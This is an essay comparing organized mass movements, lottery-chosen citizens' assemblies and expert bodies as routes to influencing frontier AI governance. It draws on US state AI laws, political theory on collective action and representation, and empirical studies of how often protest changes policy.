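# Can organized mass movements shape AI governance where expert panels and citizens' assemblies cannot?

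## Who can influence AI governance, and how would we know that they had?

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, permits and company policies that determine who may build AI systems, how developers must test them and what people may do with them. Companies and governments hold most of the formal power. People outside those institutions have three main routes to influence. They can join a mass organization, a lasting body with many members or supporters who can act together, such as a union, an environmental group or a local campaign. If a lottery picks them, they can sit in a citizens' assembly, a group that mirrors the population, hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. If they have specialist knowledge, they can serve on an expert body, meaning a committee, institute or evaluator whose standing rests on that knowledge.

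Unions and environmental groups have sometimes changed how governments regulated a technology, or whether anyone built it. Whether they could do the same with AI, and whether citizens' assemblies or expert panels would do better, depends first on what means of influence each has.

### The three routes

People choose to join a mass organization because they hold a certain job, live near a certain site or care about a cause, and many stay for years. Nobody designs the membership to resemble the public, and it usually doesn't, because the people who turn up tend to have the most at stake or the strongest views. Farrell and Han (2025), in *AI and Democratic Publics*, describe ISAIAH, a multi-faith organizing group in Minnesota that brings together 46 Muslim centers and community organizations, 500 child-care centers, clusters of churches and groups on ten college campuses. ISAIAH belonged to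 a coalition that pressed for a large package of social legislation in 2023, and the package passed although the coalition's allies held the state Senate by a single vote.

Such groups mostly produce pressure, in the form of votes, strikes, lawsuits, objections at permit hearings and bad publicity. A legislator who ignores ISAIAH may lose voters and volunteers at the next election, and an employer who ignores a union may face a stoppage. Leverage is this ability to harm the interests of a decision-maker who refuses, or to withhold something the decision-maker needs. Size alone doesn't provide it. A petition with a hundred thousand names gives little leverage if the signers neither vote in the district nor buy the product. When several mass organizations and their supporters press for the same change over a sustained period, they form a mass movement.

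The organizers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by lot (sortition), usually adjusting the draw so that the group matches the population. The best-known recent case is the French Citizens' Convention on Climate of 2019, which Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, treats as a source of lessons for AI. Its organizers selected 150 people to reflect French society on six characteristics, including age, education and location. Over seven sessions, they questioned experts, debated and wrote 149 proposals, and the organizers paid them for their time and lost earnings. Smaller versions are called citizens' panels. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), small deliberating groups like these can reach well-informed judgments but include few people, while referendums and online consultations reach many people in less depth.

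A government that ignores an assembly usually loses little. The members go home when the sessions end, and they can't call a strike or deliver a bloc of votes. The main risk is embarrassment, which grows with how much the government promised beforehand. AI companies have run similar exercises. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, mention citizen assemblies that Meta piloted and a project in which Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its chatbot, Claude. In these exercises the company picks the questions and judges the answers, so it risks even less by rejecting a recommendation.

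Governments, legislatures and companies appoint people to expert bodies for their knowledge, and these bodies produce reports, technical standards, test results and audits. A decision-maker who ignores this work loses information that is hard to get elsewhere and is easier to blame after an accident, because the warning is on record. Ter-Minassian gives three reasons for letting experts lead: scientific findings don't depend on majority agreement, public debate about AI swings between exaggerated fear and exaggerated hope, and the technology moves faster than democratic deliberation. Ter-Minassian also gives the objection that specialists can miss the social consequences of what they oversee, as they did with misinformation and privacy in the early years of the internet.

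Experts may also lack independence, because few people understand frontier models and the companies that build them hire from that small group. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law (Singer et al., 2026), discloses that one of its writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. These moves don't show that the report is biased, but they do show how closely connected experts can be to the companies they write about.

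In practice the three routes overlap. Activists lobbied members of the French convention near the building where they met, and some members felt that the experts were steering them. Farrell and Han, who favor lasting organizations over assemblies, describe how doctors and scientists dominated the early debate over the American algorithm that allocates donated kidneys, then had to make room for patients and donor families. The groups took a decade to reach a compromise, and it would be hard to credit the algorithm to any one route.

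### Who decides about frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the first decisions about it by choosing what to train, how to test it and when to release it. These companies are based in the United States, where the federal government has mostly asked for cooperation. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for early government access to the strongest models. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing or pre-clearance, according to the White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials finalized the framework in August but had not published it by September 10, as CBS News reported in *White House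 framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). At the end of September, the White House presented a further order and an industry accord, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. Senate negotiators have discussed one that would impose a duty of care on developers and let Washington block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The same draft would override state AI laws, which lawyers call preemption.

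Those state laws supply most of the binding American rules written specifically for frontier developers. The American Enterprise Institute, in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), counts three, in California, New York and Illinois, all based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, in force since January 2026, lets companies design their own risk practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices and makes public bodies responsible for checking. In New York, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register by January 1, 2027 and report safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois will add yearly audits of the largest companies, which gives outside experts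 a role with legal force, as PYMNTS reported in *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026). All three states accept compliance with equivalent federal standards in place of some of their own requirements, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). The European Union has its own AI Act, and Ter-Minassian argues that lawmakers largely shut civil society out of the negotiations over it. Local authorities, such as county boards and city councils, grant or refuse permits for data centers, where companies train and run their models. A county board has no say over what a model can do, but its permit is a veto point, a stage at which one actor can stop a project or rule.

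### What counts as shaping governance

A group shapes AI governance when it has a counterfactual effect on a binding rule, on whether someone builds a project, or on how a company behaves, meaning that the outcome differs from what would have happened without the group. Getting a hearing from these decision-makers is not enough. Delays count, and so do changes that strengthen or weaken a rule. The size of an effect can depend on where it is measured. If protests push a data center into the next county, they have a large effect on the first county but almost none on the total amount of computing. This test does not measure whether a group's proposals are good.

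Influence also comes in stages. A group may get an issue discussed, then get a decision on it, and then see officials or companies carry out that decision. Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next.

Washington at the end of 2026 is a fair example of the gap between the first stage, discussion, and the second, decision. Senator Bernie Sanders said that AI had become a major campaign issue in the November midterm elections. On November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader that the Senate was moving too slowly on AI. He asked for a plan ready on the first day, including support for independent evaluation of models (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Within days, one of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, proposed mandatory independent evaluation and legal liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI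 plan*). AI was plainly under discussion, but AI bills were still waiting in committee in December, with a new Congress due in January, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

The French convention stalled during the second stage. President Macron had promised to send its proposals "without a filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulation. The government's 2021 climate law drew on them but weakened several of the main ones, and most of the 149 never took effect in their original form.

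The third stage gets the least attention. Singer and colleagues list choices California still has to make in applying its law: which companies it should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks must be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. These choices could decide whether the law changes what companies do or only what they publish. A campaign that disbands after the governor signs the law will have no part in them, while companies have permanent legal and policy staff who can take part in them all.

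### Traps in judging influence

The most common mistake is to reason from famous successes. Winning campaigns get books and documentaries, while failed ones leave little record, so anyone who studies only the winners will think that organizing nearly always works. Assemblies and expert bodies can also look more effective than they are, because their sponsors like to publicize the recommendations that governments adopted. Focusing on failures can likewise make a route look weaker than it is. Farrell and Han illustrate the strength of organized groups with Minnesota, where the coalition won, and the weakness of assemblies with France, where the convention disappointed. Each case is a reasonable illustration of how the mechanism works, but together they provide almost no evidence of how often either route succeeds. Estimating that would require data on all the campaigns and assemblies of some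 period, including the obscure ones.

Another mistake is to credit a movement with something that costs or an accident would have caused anyway. Suppose a developer abandons a data center after months of protest, in the same quarter in which the local utility announces that it can't supply power for five years. The protesters will say they stopped it. Researchers can compare it with projects that faced the same delay but no protest. If developers dropped those too, the protest probably added little. Accidents are harder to account for, because a movement and an accident may each have an effect only in combination with the other. Van Hollen's plan cited recent cyber disruptions and worries about AI hacking, so campaigners alone probably didn't create the new urgency in the Senate. But an incident may lead to a law only if some organization has a draft ready and members willing to call their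 representatives. In that case the incident and the organization were both necessary, and it makes little sense to divide the credit into percentages.

It's also easy to mistake agreement with a policy for influence over it. Suppose that in January, before anyone has organized, five of a county board's seven members have privately concluded that a proposed data center would use too much water. In March residents start a campaign and collect 4,000 signatures against it. In April a panel of 30 residents drawn by lot recommends refusing the permit, as does a hydrologist hired by the county. In May the board refuses it by five votes to two. The campaign celebrates, the panel's uptake (the share of its recommendations that the authorities adopt) is 100 percent, and the hydrologist's report looks decisive. But none of the three changed the outcome, because the five votes were already there in January.

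Suppose instead that only three members opposed the project in January, and two more turned against it after the campaign threatened to run candidates against them. The campaign would then have caused the refusal. But the signatures, the recommendation, the report and the final vote are the same in both versions, so nobody could tell from the public record of the decision which one had happened.

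A Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek found that 91 percent of Americans want safety guardrails for AI and that 74 percent don't trust the leaders of AI companies. If Congress passes an AI safety law in 2027, nearly every organization that asked for guardrails will be able to say that it got what it wanted. So will some of the companies, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he will advocate for strong guardrails. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, suspects that technology executives write the rules meant to restrain them. Whether or not he is right, when campaigners and a regulated company both support a rule, we can't tell from its passage whose support counted.

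Influence can also go unrecorded. Cohen and Suzor argue that the mere prospect of an organized challenge keeps powerholders responsive. If so, some of a movement's largest effects would be projects and clauses that nobody dared to propose, and a count of visible victories would miss them. But any group can claim such effects. A claim is credible when there is some evidence for it, such as an internal memo, testimony from someone present when the decision was made, or a company that avoids counties with active campaigns and builds in otherwise similar ones without them.

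For visible decisions, the most useful evidence of influence is often what decision-makers said, or how they voted, before the pressure began, because it gives a baseline. The next most useful is a comparison between similar places with and without a campaign, although campaigns tend to form where people already expect to win, which makes them look more effective than they are. A group's own account of its victory is weaker evidence, and so is a politician's denial that protesters had any influence, since both have reasons to tell the story that way.

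## Why might an organized movement have power that a citizens' assembly lacks?

A citizens' assembly usually disbands around the time politicians start deciding what to do with its recommendations. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han think this is a serious weakness that better procedures won't fix. Their essay *AI and Democratic Publics*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in August 2025, replies to researchers and AI companies who treat democracy mainly as choosing people by lot and having them reason together.

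### Lasting groups and temporary panels

Farrell and Han treat politics as a never-ending contest between organized groups. A party that loses an election gives up power because it expects a fair chance of winning a later one. A group that loses a vote on one bill keeps bargaining because there will be other bills. If the losers expected no further chances, they would have little reason to accept defeat. Each side therefore needs opponents who will still be around in ten years and can keep their word.

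In Farrell and Han's view, people work out what they want inside families, churches, unions and campaigns, and they also learn there how much of it they are willing to give up. Farrell and Han reject the view that each citizen arrives with opinions and a good procedure combines them. A warehouse worker may feel that her job has become worse since the scheduling software arrived. At a union meeting she finds that others feel the same, and together they turn the complaint into a demand for a week's notice of any schedule change. She would have preferred a raise, but she backs the demand because next year the others may back hers.

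A citizens' assembly doesn't last long enough for its members to become a group with shared interests. They meet as strangers, try to put their own interests aside, and go home. People outside the assembly never joined it, so they feel no loyalty to its conclusions. Farrell and Han conclude that assemblies can supplement the contest between groups but can't replace it. They concede that a long-running assembly would probably do better, but only by becoming a group with shared interests of its own. They also admit that they draw the contrast more sharply than the real disagreement warrants.

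This argument is about what keeps a democracy stable, not how to win concessions from a government or a company, but permanence helps with that too. ISAIAH, the Minnesota organizing group, can threaten a senator with the next election, but it can also offer help or accept half of what it wants this year in return for the other half later. An assembly that is about to dissolve can't make that kind of bargain.

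Farrell's companion post on Programmable Mutter, *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, adds a point about authority from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. She examined the idea that a body represents people by resembling them, as a map resembles a country. A good map gives accurate information, but nobody authorizes it to act or holds it to account. Farrell thinks this kind of representation suits AI companies rather well. In 2023, OpenAI invited proposals for democratic ways to decide questions such as when a chatbot should criticize public figures. The invitation left out who decides on new releases and who gets the money, and OpenAI did not promise to follow the results. Farrell doesn't regard the whole enterprise as cynical, and says that many people working on it are sincere.

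### What the kidney and Minnesota cases show

Farrell and Han take their first case, the American kidney allocation algorithm, from *Voices in the Code*, a 2022 book by David Robinson. The algorithm weighs factors such as age and medical history, so changing the weights can decide who lives. If it favors younger patients, each kidney will tend to provide more years of life, but an older patient who has waited longer may die waiting. After a decade, doctors, patients and donor families reached a compromise, which one participant compared to making sausage but most could accept.

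The case is good evidence that people without technical training can help write a technical rule, and that opponents can compromise when they have to keep dealing with one another. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of pressure, because the argument took place largely inside a medical rule-making process, and Farrell and Han describe no strike, boycott or electoral threat. We also cannot tell whether a panel drawn by lot would have reached a similar compromise in one year instead of ten.

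ISAIAH faced its hardest test in 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, which had protected abortion rights nationwide. Progressive Christians in the organization were furious. The Muslim coalition, the Black barbershop group and some of the rural members supported the decision. ISAIAH was then building toward the campaign for the 2023 laws, and the split could have ended it. But its organizers already met for four hours every other Monday, and leaders from each constituency met for three hours a month, to argue out this kind of conflict. They restated their shared goals, agreed on where each group would pursue its own, and stayed together.

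A group of strangers would have found that very hard. It is less clear how much the laws owed to ISAIAH. The story comes from Han's interview with Doran Schrantz, who ran the organization at the time. *Organizing Was the Heartbeat* (Flynn, Gomez and colleagues, 2024), a longer history, also comes from participants, including Schrantz and a state legislator. An interview with Schrantz in The Forge, a magazine for organizers, begins with an acknowledgment that several other organizations had put in years of work. Democrats also won the state Senate in November 2022, which gave them the governorship and both chambers. Without that, most of the package would probably have failed, however united ISAIAH was.

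Convergence's *Behind Every Progressive Policy Is Good Organizing* lists several laws that Governor Tim Walz signed, including free school meals, a clean-energy requirement for power plants by 2040, and a legal right to abortion. It is hard to credit ISAIAH as a whole with the abortion law, since the issue had divided its members. But with a one-vote majority, a single defecting senator could have sunk any contested bill, so a coalition that kept its allies in line may well have been necessary for the other laws. I think Minnesota shows that a lasting organization can hold together people who disagree until a political opportunity comes, but not that it creates the opportunity.

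### Why some groups organize and others don't

The idea of loyalty in this argument comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. When an organization disappoints people, they can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives their complaints time to work. ISAIAH's Christians could have left in 2022, and negotiation was possible because they stayed. Assembly members never face that choice, because they all leave on the same date.

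Most large groups with a common interest have no lasting organization, however useful one would be. Olson (1965) explains why in *The Logic of Collective Action*. Suppose a rule on AI-driven pricing would save a million shoppers $40 a year each and cost one retailer $15 million. Together the shoppers would save $40 million a year, and a campaign for the rule would cost $1 million, or $1 each. But one shopper's dollar makes no noticeable difference, and if the rule passes she will get her $40 whether or not she paid. Shoppers who think only of their own interest will therefore keep their dollars. The retailer has the whole $15 million at stake, so it hires lobbyists.

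Olson thought large groups escape this trap only if they can compel people to contribute or offer members something that outsiders don't get. Some unions can make everyone in a workplace pay dues, and a professional association can sell its members insurance or a journal. Political influence is then a by-product of an organization that people joined, or had to join, for other reasons. Olson thought groups that can do neither go unheard, among them consumers, taxpayers and migrant farm workers.

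In September 1965, the year Olson's book presented farm workers as an unorganized group, grape pickers in Delano, California, began a strike that grew into a national boycott and won them union contracts in 1970. Hirschman (1974), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty: Further Reflections*, offers a reason why Olson's argument sometimes fails. He agrees that many people who seem apathetic do care but hope somebody else will do the work. But the protests of 1970, after the invasion of Cambodia and the shooting of students at Kent State University, convinced him that taking part can become a reward in itself. People who can't yet get the policy they want can still value fighting for it. He expected this most where the public interest is at stake. For example, car buyers would respond to an ugly design by buying another car and to a dangerous one by protesting.

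Hirschman noticed that the appetite for public action comes and goes far more abruptly than ordinary tastes do. His theory therefore explains outbursts better than it explains organizations that last for decades, which still seem to need the dues and member benefits that Olson described. Safer frontier models benefit everyone, and Olson expected people to leave the work of securing such goods to others. He noted an exception for utopian movements, since even a tiny share of an infinite benefit could be worth a sacrifice. Someone who thinks frontier AI could end human life might reason similarly about preventing an enormous loss, which would help explain a small and very committed membership. Olson himself doubted that such reasoning was the best way to explain utopian groups.

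An assembly gets around the free-rider problem by inviting members, paying them and giving them time, so a consumer or taxpayer with $40 at stake has a reason to study the issue. This gives diffuse interests a hearing without waiting for consumers to organize, but it doesn't give them a way to enforce what they conclude.

In the early 2000s, Archon Fung and the sociologist Erik Olin Wright studied schemes that bring citizens and officials together to solve local problems. In *Countervailing Power in Empowered Participatory Governance*, they use "countervailing power" for whatever reduces the advantages of people who are normally powerful. Where it is missing, they argue, the stronger side sets the rules of cooperation. It can narrow the agenda, choose who attends and treat the result as mere advice, until participation is only "window dressing".

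Fung and Wright's Chicago example shows how this happens. Community organizations pushed the city toward policing in which residents and officers met to set priorities together. The mayor and the police department later shut those organizations out. The meetings went on, but residents had lost the people who trained them and who weren't easily intimidated by the police, and Fung and Wright think the discussions probably suffered.

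Fung and Wright also describe the limits of organized groups. In the logging town of Quincy, California, about twenty environmentalists, timber businessmen and local officials met in the library and worked out a plan for 2.5 million acres of forest. It protected a million roadless acres and allowed some logging to reduce the risk of fire. The Sierra Club and other national organizations fought the plan because they feared that the timber industry would dominate any such talks in towns without strong local environmentalists. Congress adopted it in 1998 despite their opposition. According to Fung and Wright, organizations built to win fights are often poor at this kind of joint work. They operate in national politics, know more about lobbying than about forests, and rally members with stories of victims and culprits that make compromise look like betrayal. A movement could likewise be strong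 enough to get an AI safety law passed but have nobody who can design the tests the law requires.

### Whom does an assembly speak for?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont's objection to assemblies has more to do with consent than with leverage. Suppose 40 percent of the public favors licensing frontier models. An assembly of 100 people starts with 40 in favor, hears evidence for six weekends, and ends with 70 in favor. It no longer resembles the public, because its members have learned things that everyone else hasn't. The change may be an improvement, but the rest of the country took no part in it and heard none of the arguments. To obey the assembly, they would have to accept its conclusion without sharing its reasons.

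Lafont calls this "blind deference". In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, she defends using assemblies to inform public debate but opposes giving them the power to decide. A minister who follows the 70 also faces a practical problem, because 60 percent of voters are still against or undecided and the assembly can't deliver their support.

Lafont's reasoning doesn't favor mass organizations, though, if they claim to speak for everyone. Nobody outside ISAIAH agreed to its program either. But a union or a church coalition normally claims to speak for its members, who can leave.

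### Landemore's case for assemblies

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, has made the fullest case for citizens' assemblies, notably in the 2020 book *Open Democracy*. Part of her argument is that selection by lottery is more equal. Elections favor people with money, connections and confidence, and mass organizations favor people with time, but a lottery gives a night-shift cleaner the same chance of a seat as a retired lawyer. In practice most people who are invited decline, which weakens the argument, though union meetings have no better turnout.

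Critics also question the competence of citizens' assemblies, saying that complicated questions call for specialists. Equality by Lot (2021), a blog about sortition, summarizes Landemore's answer: experts can advise the amateurs, and a diverse group often reasons better than a group made up only of experts. The blog complains that the book gives the point about advisers a single paragraph. The point needs more discussion in the case of AI, because few specialists are independent of the developers.

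Landemore's third reason is that assemblies are harder to capture. Their members don't have to raise campaign money or win reelection, and a company can't court them years in advance because nobody knows who they will be. Lobbyists can still reach members once they have been selected, as happened at the French convention, and can try to influence the briefing materials. But a legislator who needs donations every two years is an easier target.

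In August 2026, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, applied these ideas to AI. The occasion was a statement in July, "We Must Act Now", in which more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 17 of them Nobel laureates, called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI for society's benefit. Landemore objected that the statement gave the public no part in the steering, and proposed a global deliberation in three tiers:

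- Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, which between them reach a large share of humanity, would ask their users what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Models would turn the answers into a draft "constitution" for AI within months, and could show where regions disagree.
- People from around the world would then debate the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct or replace parts of it.
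- Countries would hold local and national assemblies, if possible with referendums. A final global assembly, which the United Nations would be best placed to convene, could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

The order reflects a worry about time. If AI advances as fast as some forecasters expect, there will at least be a draft, and if it doesn't, the slower work takes over. Landemore would have preferred to start with in-person assemblies.

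Landemore concedes that chatbot users don't represent humanity, so the first draft would have limited legitimacy. But she points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected those texts instead of discarding them. The models are also biased. The Economist compared 25 of them with a values survey covering 88 countries, and found some more secular or more individualist than any society surveyed. It would be hard to check how a model turned millions of answers into one text. Landemore suggests having several models argue, which would leave a record of rejected positions, but a few companies would still control all the models.

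These concessions matter most for the chatbot consultation, which would set the terms for everything after it. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions, partly because people with conflicting interests need a procedure they can see is fair. A draft that later assemblies may rewrite isn't a formal decision, but people asked to amend a text tend to leave most of it in place.

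The finished constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is not itself enforceable in court and which governments break daily, but which has gained weight over decades because people invoke it. The comparison seems to me to help Farrell and Han as much as Landemore, because the declaration gained much of its weight through organizations such as Amnesty International, founded in 1961, which spent years publicizing violations. Landemore also expects countries that refuse to take part to lose access to joint research or chip supplies, but governments, not the assembly, control that access, and they would need some reason to cut it off. The plan also depends at the start on the consent of Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whom she addresses by name. Their companies have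 run smaller consultations without giving up any decisions.

### Are assemblies weak, or only weak alone?

Farrell and Han give good reasons to expect little from an assembly that can only advise and has no allies. An advisory committee of professors with no outside support is in much the same position, so these reasons don't show that choosing people by lot makes a body weak.

*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) offers some evidence on this question by comparing official and community records on three American public-sector technologies. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment. The county held meetings about it with caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups and a judge, but the families being scored don't appear as participants in any document the researchers examined. In Detroit, a coalition spoke against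 police facial recognition at repeated council hearings, but the council extended the contract in 2020. A 2021 ordinance then required a hearing and a council vote before the police could acquire new surveillance technology, but it let the police define the emergencies in which they could skip both.

In Oakland, by contrast, residents who had organized against a surveillance center at the port won an ordinance in 2016 that set up a Privacy Advisory Commission. Under a later ordinance, the city council must consider the commission's recommendation and find that the benefits outweigh the costs before it approves any surveillance technology. Consultation had some force there because campaigners had first secured it in law.

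Three cases chosen for their differences can't establish a general rule, and none of them involved a panel chosen by lottery. Detroit also had an organized coalition, which lost the vote on the contract and got a law with a large gap in it. But the comparison fits what Fung and Wright found in Chicago, and suggests that a panel's legal position matters more than how its members were chosen. Pandey and Saxena think other cities could copy Oakland's rules without repeating its history, since civil liberties groups circulate model laws. A council could also give a randomly chosen panel that legal position, for instance by refusing data center permits until the panel has reported. The panel would then have leverage, because developers and the council would need its report.

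Wright evidently saw no contradiction here, since he and John Gastil wrote the opening chapter of *Legislature by Lot* (2019), which proposes a chamber chosen by lot alongside an elected one. The harder question is who would pass such a law and then protect it. Oakland's commission consisted of nine volunteers with no full-time staff, and a lawsuit later accused the police and the city attorney of withholding documents it had requested. Chicago's mayor shut out organizations that had members and experience. A panel with neither would be even easier to abolish or deny information, so even one with legal powers probably needs an outside organization that will sue, or turn up at the next council meeting, when officials ignore the panel.

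### Winning and being entitled to win

Olson's theory suggests that the strength of organized groups often won't match what most people want. Suppose hospitals plan to have AI read routine X-rays. Five thousand technicians would each lose $30,000 a year, or $150 million in all, and ten million patients would each save $25, or $250 million. The technicians have a union and will fight the plan, while hardly any patients will write a letter. If the hospitals drop the plan, that shows the technicians were organized, but not what most people wanted. It doesn't show who was right either, since one can reasonably think that losing a livelihood is worse than paying $25 more.

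Farrell and Han acknowledge that organized groups see only part of the whole, and that civic associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis rise. They argue that democratic politics can't work without such groups, which can be true even if a particular group is wrong.

So the union has power but no special right to decide for the patients. An assembly that considered the question carefully would have better information but, if Lafont is right, no such right either. In most democracies that right belongs to voters and the officials they can vote out. Landemore would extend it to assemblies, because elections keep most ordinary people out of office. I find Lafont more persuasive where an assembly would have the final word, because the people it overruled could neither vote it out nor leave.

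An assembly can still be a useful check on a movement. If the technicians' union asks for a moratorium, and an assembly of people with no stake supports it after hearing both sides, the union can say more credibly that it isn't only protecting its members' wages. If the assembly rejects the moratorium, the union keeps its leverage, but legislators have a respectable reason to resist.

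## How often do protest and organizing change policy?

ISAIAH's coalition won its laws in Minnesota, and Detroit's coalition lost its vote on facial recognition. Individual cases like these don't show which outcome is more common, so some political scientists and sociologists have counted outcomes across large sets of policies or decades of protest. Most find smaller effects than the famous campaigns suggest, although these counts also have serious weaknesses.

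### Interest groups in Washington

The best-known count is by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 cases from 1981 to 2002 in which a national poll asked whether people favored a particular change in federal policy, and recorded whether the government made the change within four years. They estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, who stood in for the rich. They also recorded which powerful interest groups took each side, and separated business groups from mass-based ones such as unions and the National Rifle Association.

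The views of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted policy when considered separately. When Gilens and Page put them into a single regression, the coefficient for average citizens fell to nearly zero (.05), compared with .78 for affluent citizens, .43 for business groups and .24 for mass-based groups. Each predictor runs from 0 to 1, so the .24 means, roughly, that a proposal with the strongest mass-group support in the data was 24 percentage points more likely to become policy than one with the strongest mass-group opposition, if everyone else's views stayed the same.

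Several newspapers reported that the United States was an oligarchy. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir 2015) showed that the statistical method behind that claim can badly understate the influence of average citizens. Average citizens and the affluent mostly want the same things (the correlation is .78), so a regression has little information for separating their influence. Bashir generated artificial data with the same correlation and gave average citizens a true coefficient of about .4, more than half that of the affluent. In over 20 percent of the runs, the method still estimated average citizens' influence as essentially zero. In the 185 real cases where the two groups disagreed, average citizens got their way 47 percent of the time. That figure probably overstates their influence, because they more often wanted to keep things as they were, which is easier than changing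 them.

Bashir also doubted the finding on mass organizations, which matters more for protest and organizing. Gilens and Page wrote that mass-based groups have "little or no independent influence", but their coefficient of .24 is highly statistically significant. When they adjusted for the number of groups, an average mass-based group had about as much influence as an average business group. Business did better mainly because about twice as many of its groups were active on each issue, and Bashir points out that Gilens and Page had added some of those business groups to the list themselves. This fits Olson's view that the main difficulty is getting organized in the first place.

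Mass groups have influence, but they do not necessarily want what the public wants. Across all the issues, their positions correlated with average opinion at only .12. Unions and AARP, the retirees' organization, tended to side with the average citizen, while gun owners' groups tended not to.

The data record which side a group took but not what it did, so a union that changed ten votes looks the same as one that endorsed a bill already certain to pass. The full model explains only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes, so it leaves out most of what decides a policy.

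### Two decades of protest

In a 2004 book, the political scientist Marco Giugni studied protest by the ecology, antinuclear and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland from 1975 to 1995. For the American part, which he reported separately in *Useless Protest?* (2007), he counted protests covered in the Sunday and Monday editions of the New York Times. He then tested whether more protest in one year went with a change the next year in environmental spending, nuclear power generation, permits for nuclear plants or defense spending.

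Giugni found that protest on its own had no effect in the direction the protesters wanted. More peace protest preceded higher defense spending, probably because the Reagan administration's military buildup drove both. Protest didn't shift public opinion either, which rules out one indirect route to policy change. Giugni did find effects when protest coincided with support from the public or politicians. Environmental protest was associated with faster growth in the Environmental Protection Agency's budget in years when politicians also spoke up for the cause and the public wanted more spending. Antinuclear protest, combined with public opposition to new plants, was associated with slower growth in nuclear generation. No combination helped the peace movement. Giugni calls this a joint effect and rates it as moderate at best.

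He acknowledges the weaknesses. He had at most 20 yearly observations for each test, did not control for other factors such as the state of the economy, and left out the movements' opponents. Because he tested the three factors multiplied together, without including each one separately, some of the joint effect may come from the politicians alone.

*The Policy Impact of Social Movements* (Giugni and Yamasaki, 2009) reanalyzed the three-country data with a technique that sorts cases by the combination of conditions present instead of estimating averages, and largely confirmed the joint effect. The paper also lists its 30 episodes, which allows a cruder count. Policy shifted after 5 of the 14 high-protest episodes and 6 of the 16 low-protest ones, which is about the same rate. The results differ a great deal by movement, however. Environmental policy shifted after three of four high-protest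 episodes and none of five low-protest ones. For the peace movement, policy shifted after one of six high-protest episodes and five of seven low-protest ones, though several of those low-protest episodes fell near the end of the Cold War, when governments had other reasons to cut their armies. For the antinuclear movement, policy shifted after one in four episodes at either level of protest.

Petrow thinks researchers miss effects when they study one movement's influence on one policy. He pooled data on American protests from 1972 to 1995 and found that liberal movements shifted both national opinion and the ideological direction of votes in Congress. The effect was stronger when Democrats held more seats, so allies matter in his results too.

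### Environmental laws in Congress

The most optimistic figures come from Jon Agnone, a sociologist who compared how environmental protest, public opinion and lobbying affected federal environmental law between 1960 and 1998. An earlier version of the research covered 406 bills that Congress passed. Its main finding was that public opinion has little effect unless protest directs politicians' attention to it, according to the University of Washington's *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (2004). By 2007 Agnone estimated that each protest raised the likelihood of pro-environmental legislation by 1.2 percent, according to Grist's *Where does our power originate*. At that rate, if Congress would otherwise have passed ten such laws in a year, one more protest would have raised the expected number to about 10.12.

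Agnone concluded that protest and public opinion amplify each other, while lobbying does little. Activists liked this conclusion, and the Grist article argued that environmental organizations were wasting most of the $150 million a year they spent on communications and advocacy. Nearly two decades later, the Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) still cites Agnone prominently. The fund pays for climate protest, so it has an interest in the answer.

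Other researchers got nearly the opposite result from similar material. In *Friends or Foes*, which follows more than 12,000 environmental bills from 1973 to 1996, lobbying by environmental groups sped up passage and protest did not. The choice of years may explain part of the disagreement. Protest and lawmaking both ran high around 1970, the year of the first Earth Day and the Clean Air Act, so any study that includes those years will find the two correlated. Protesters may have pushed Congress to act, or a general rise in concern may have led to both the protests and the laws.

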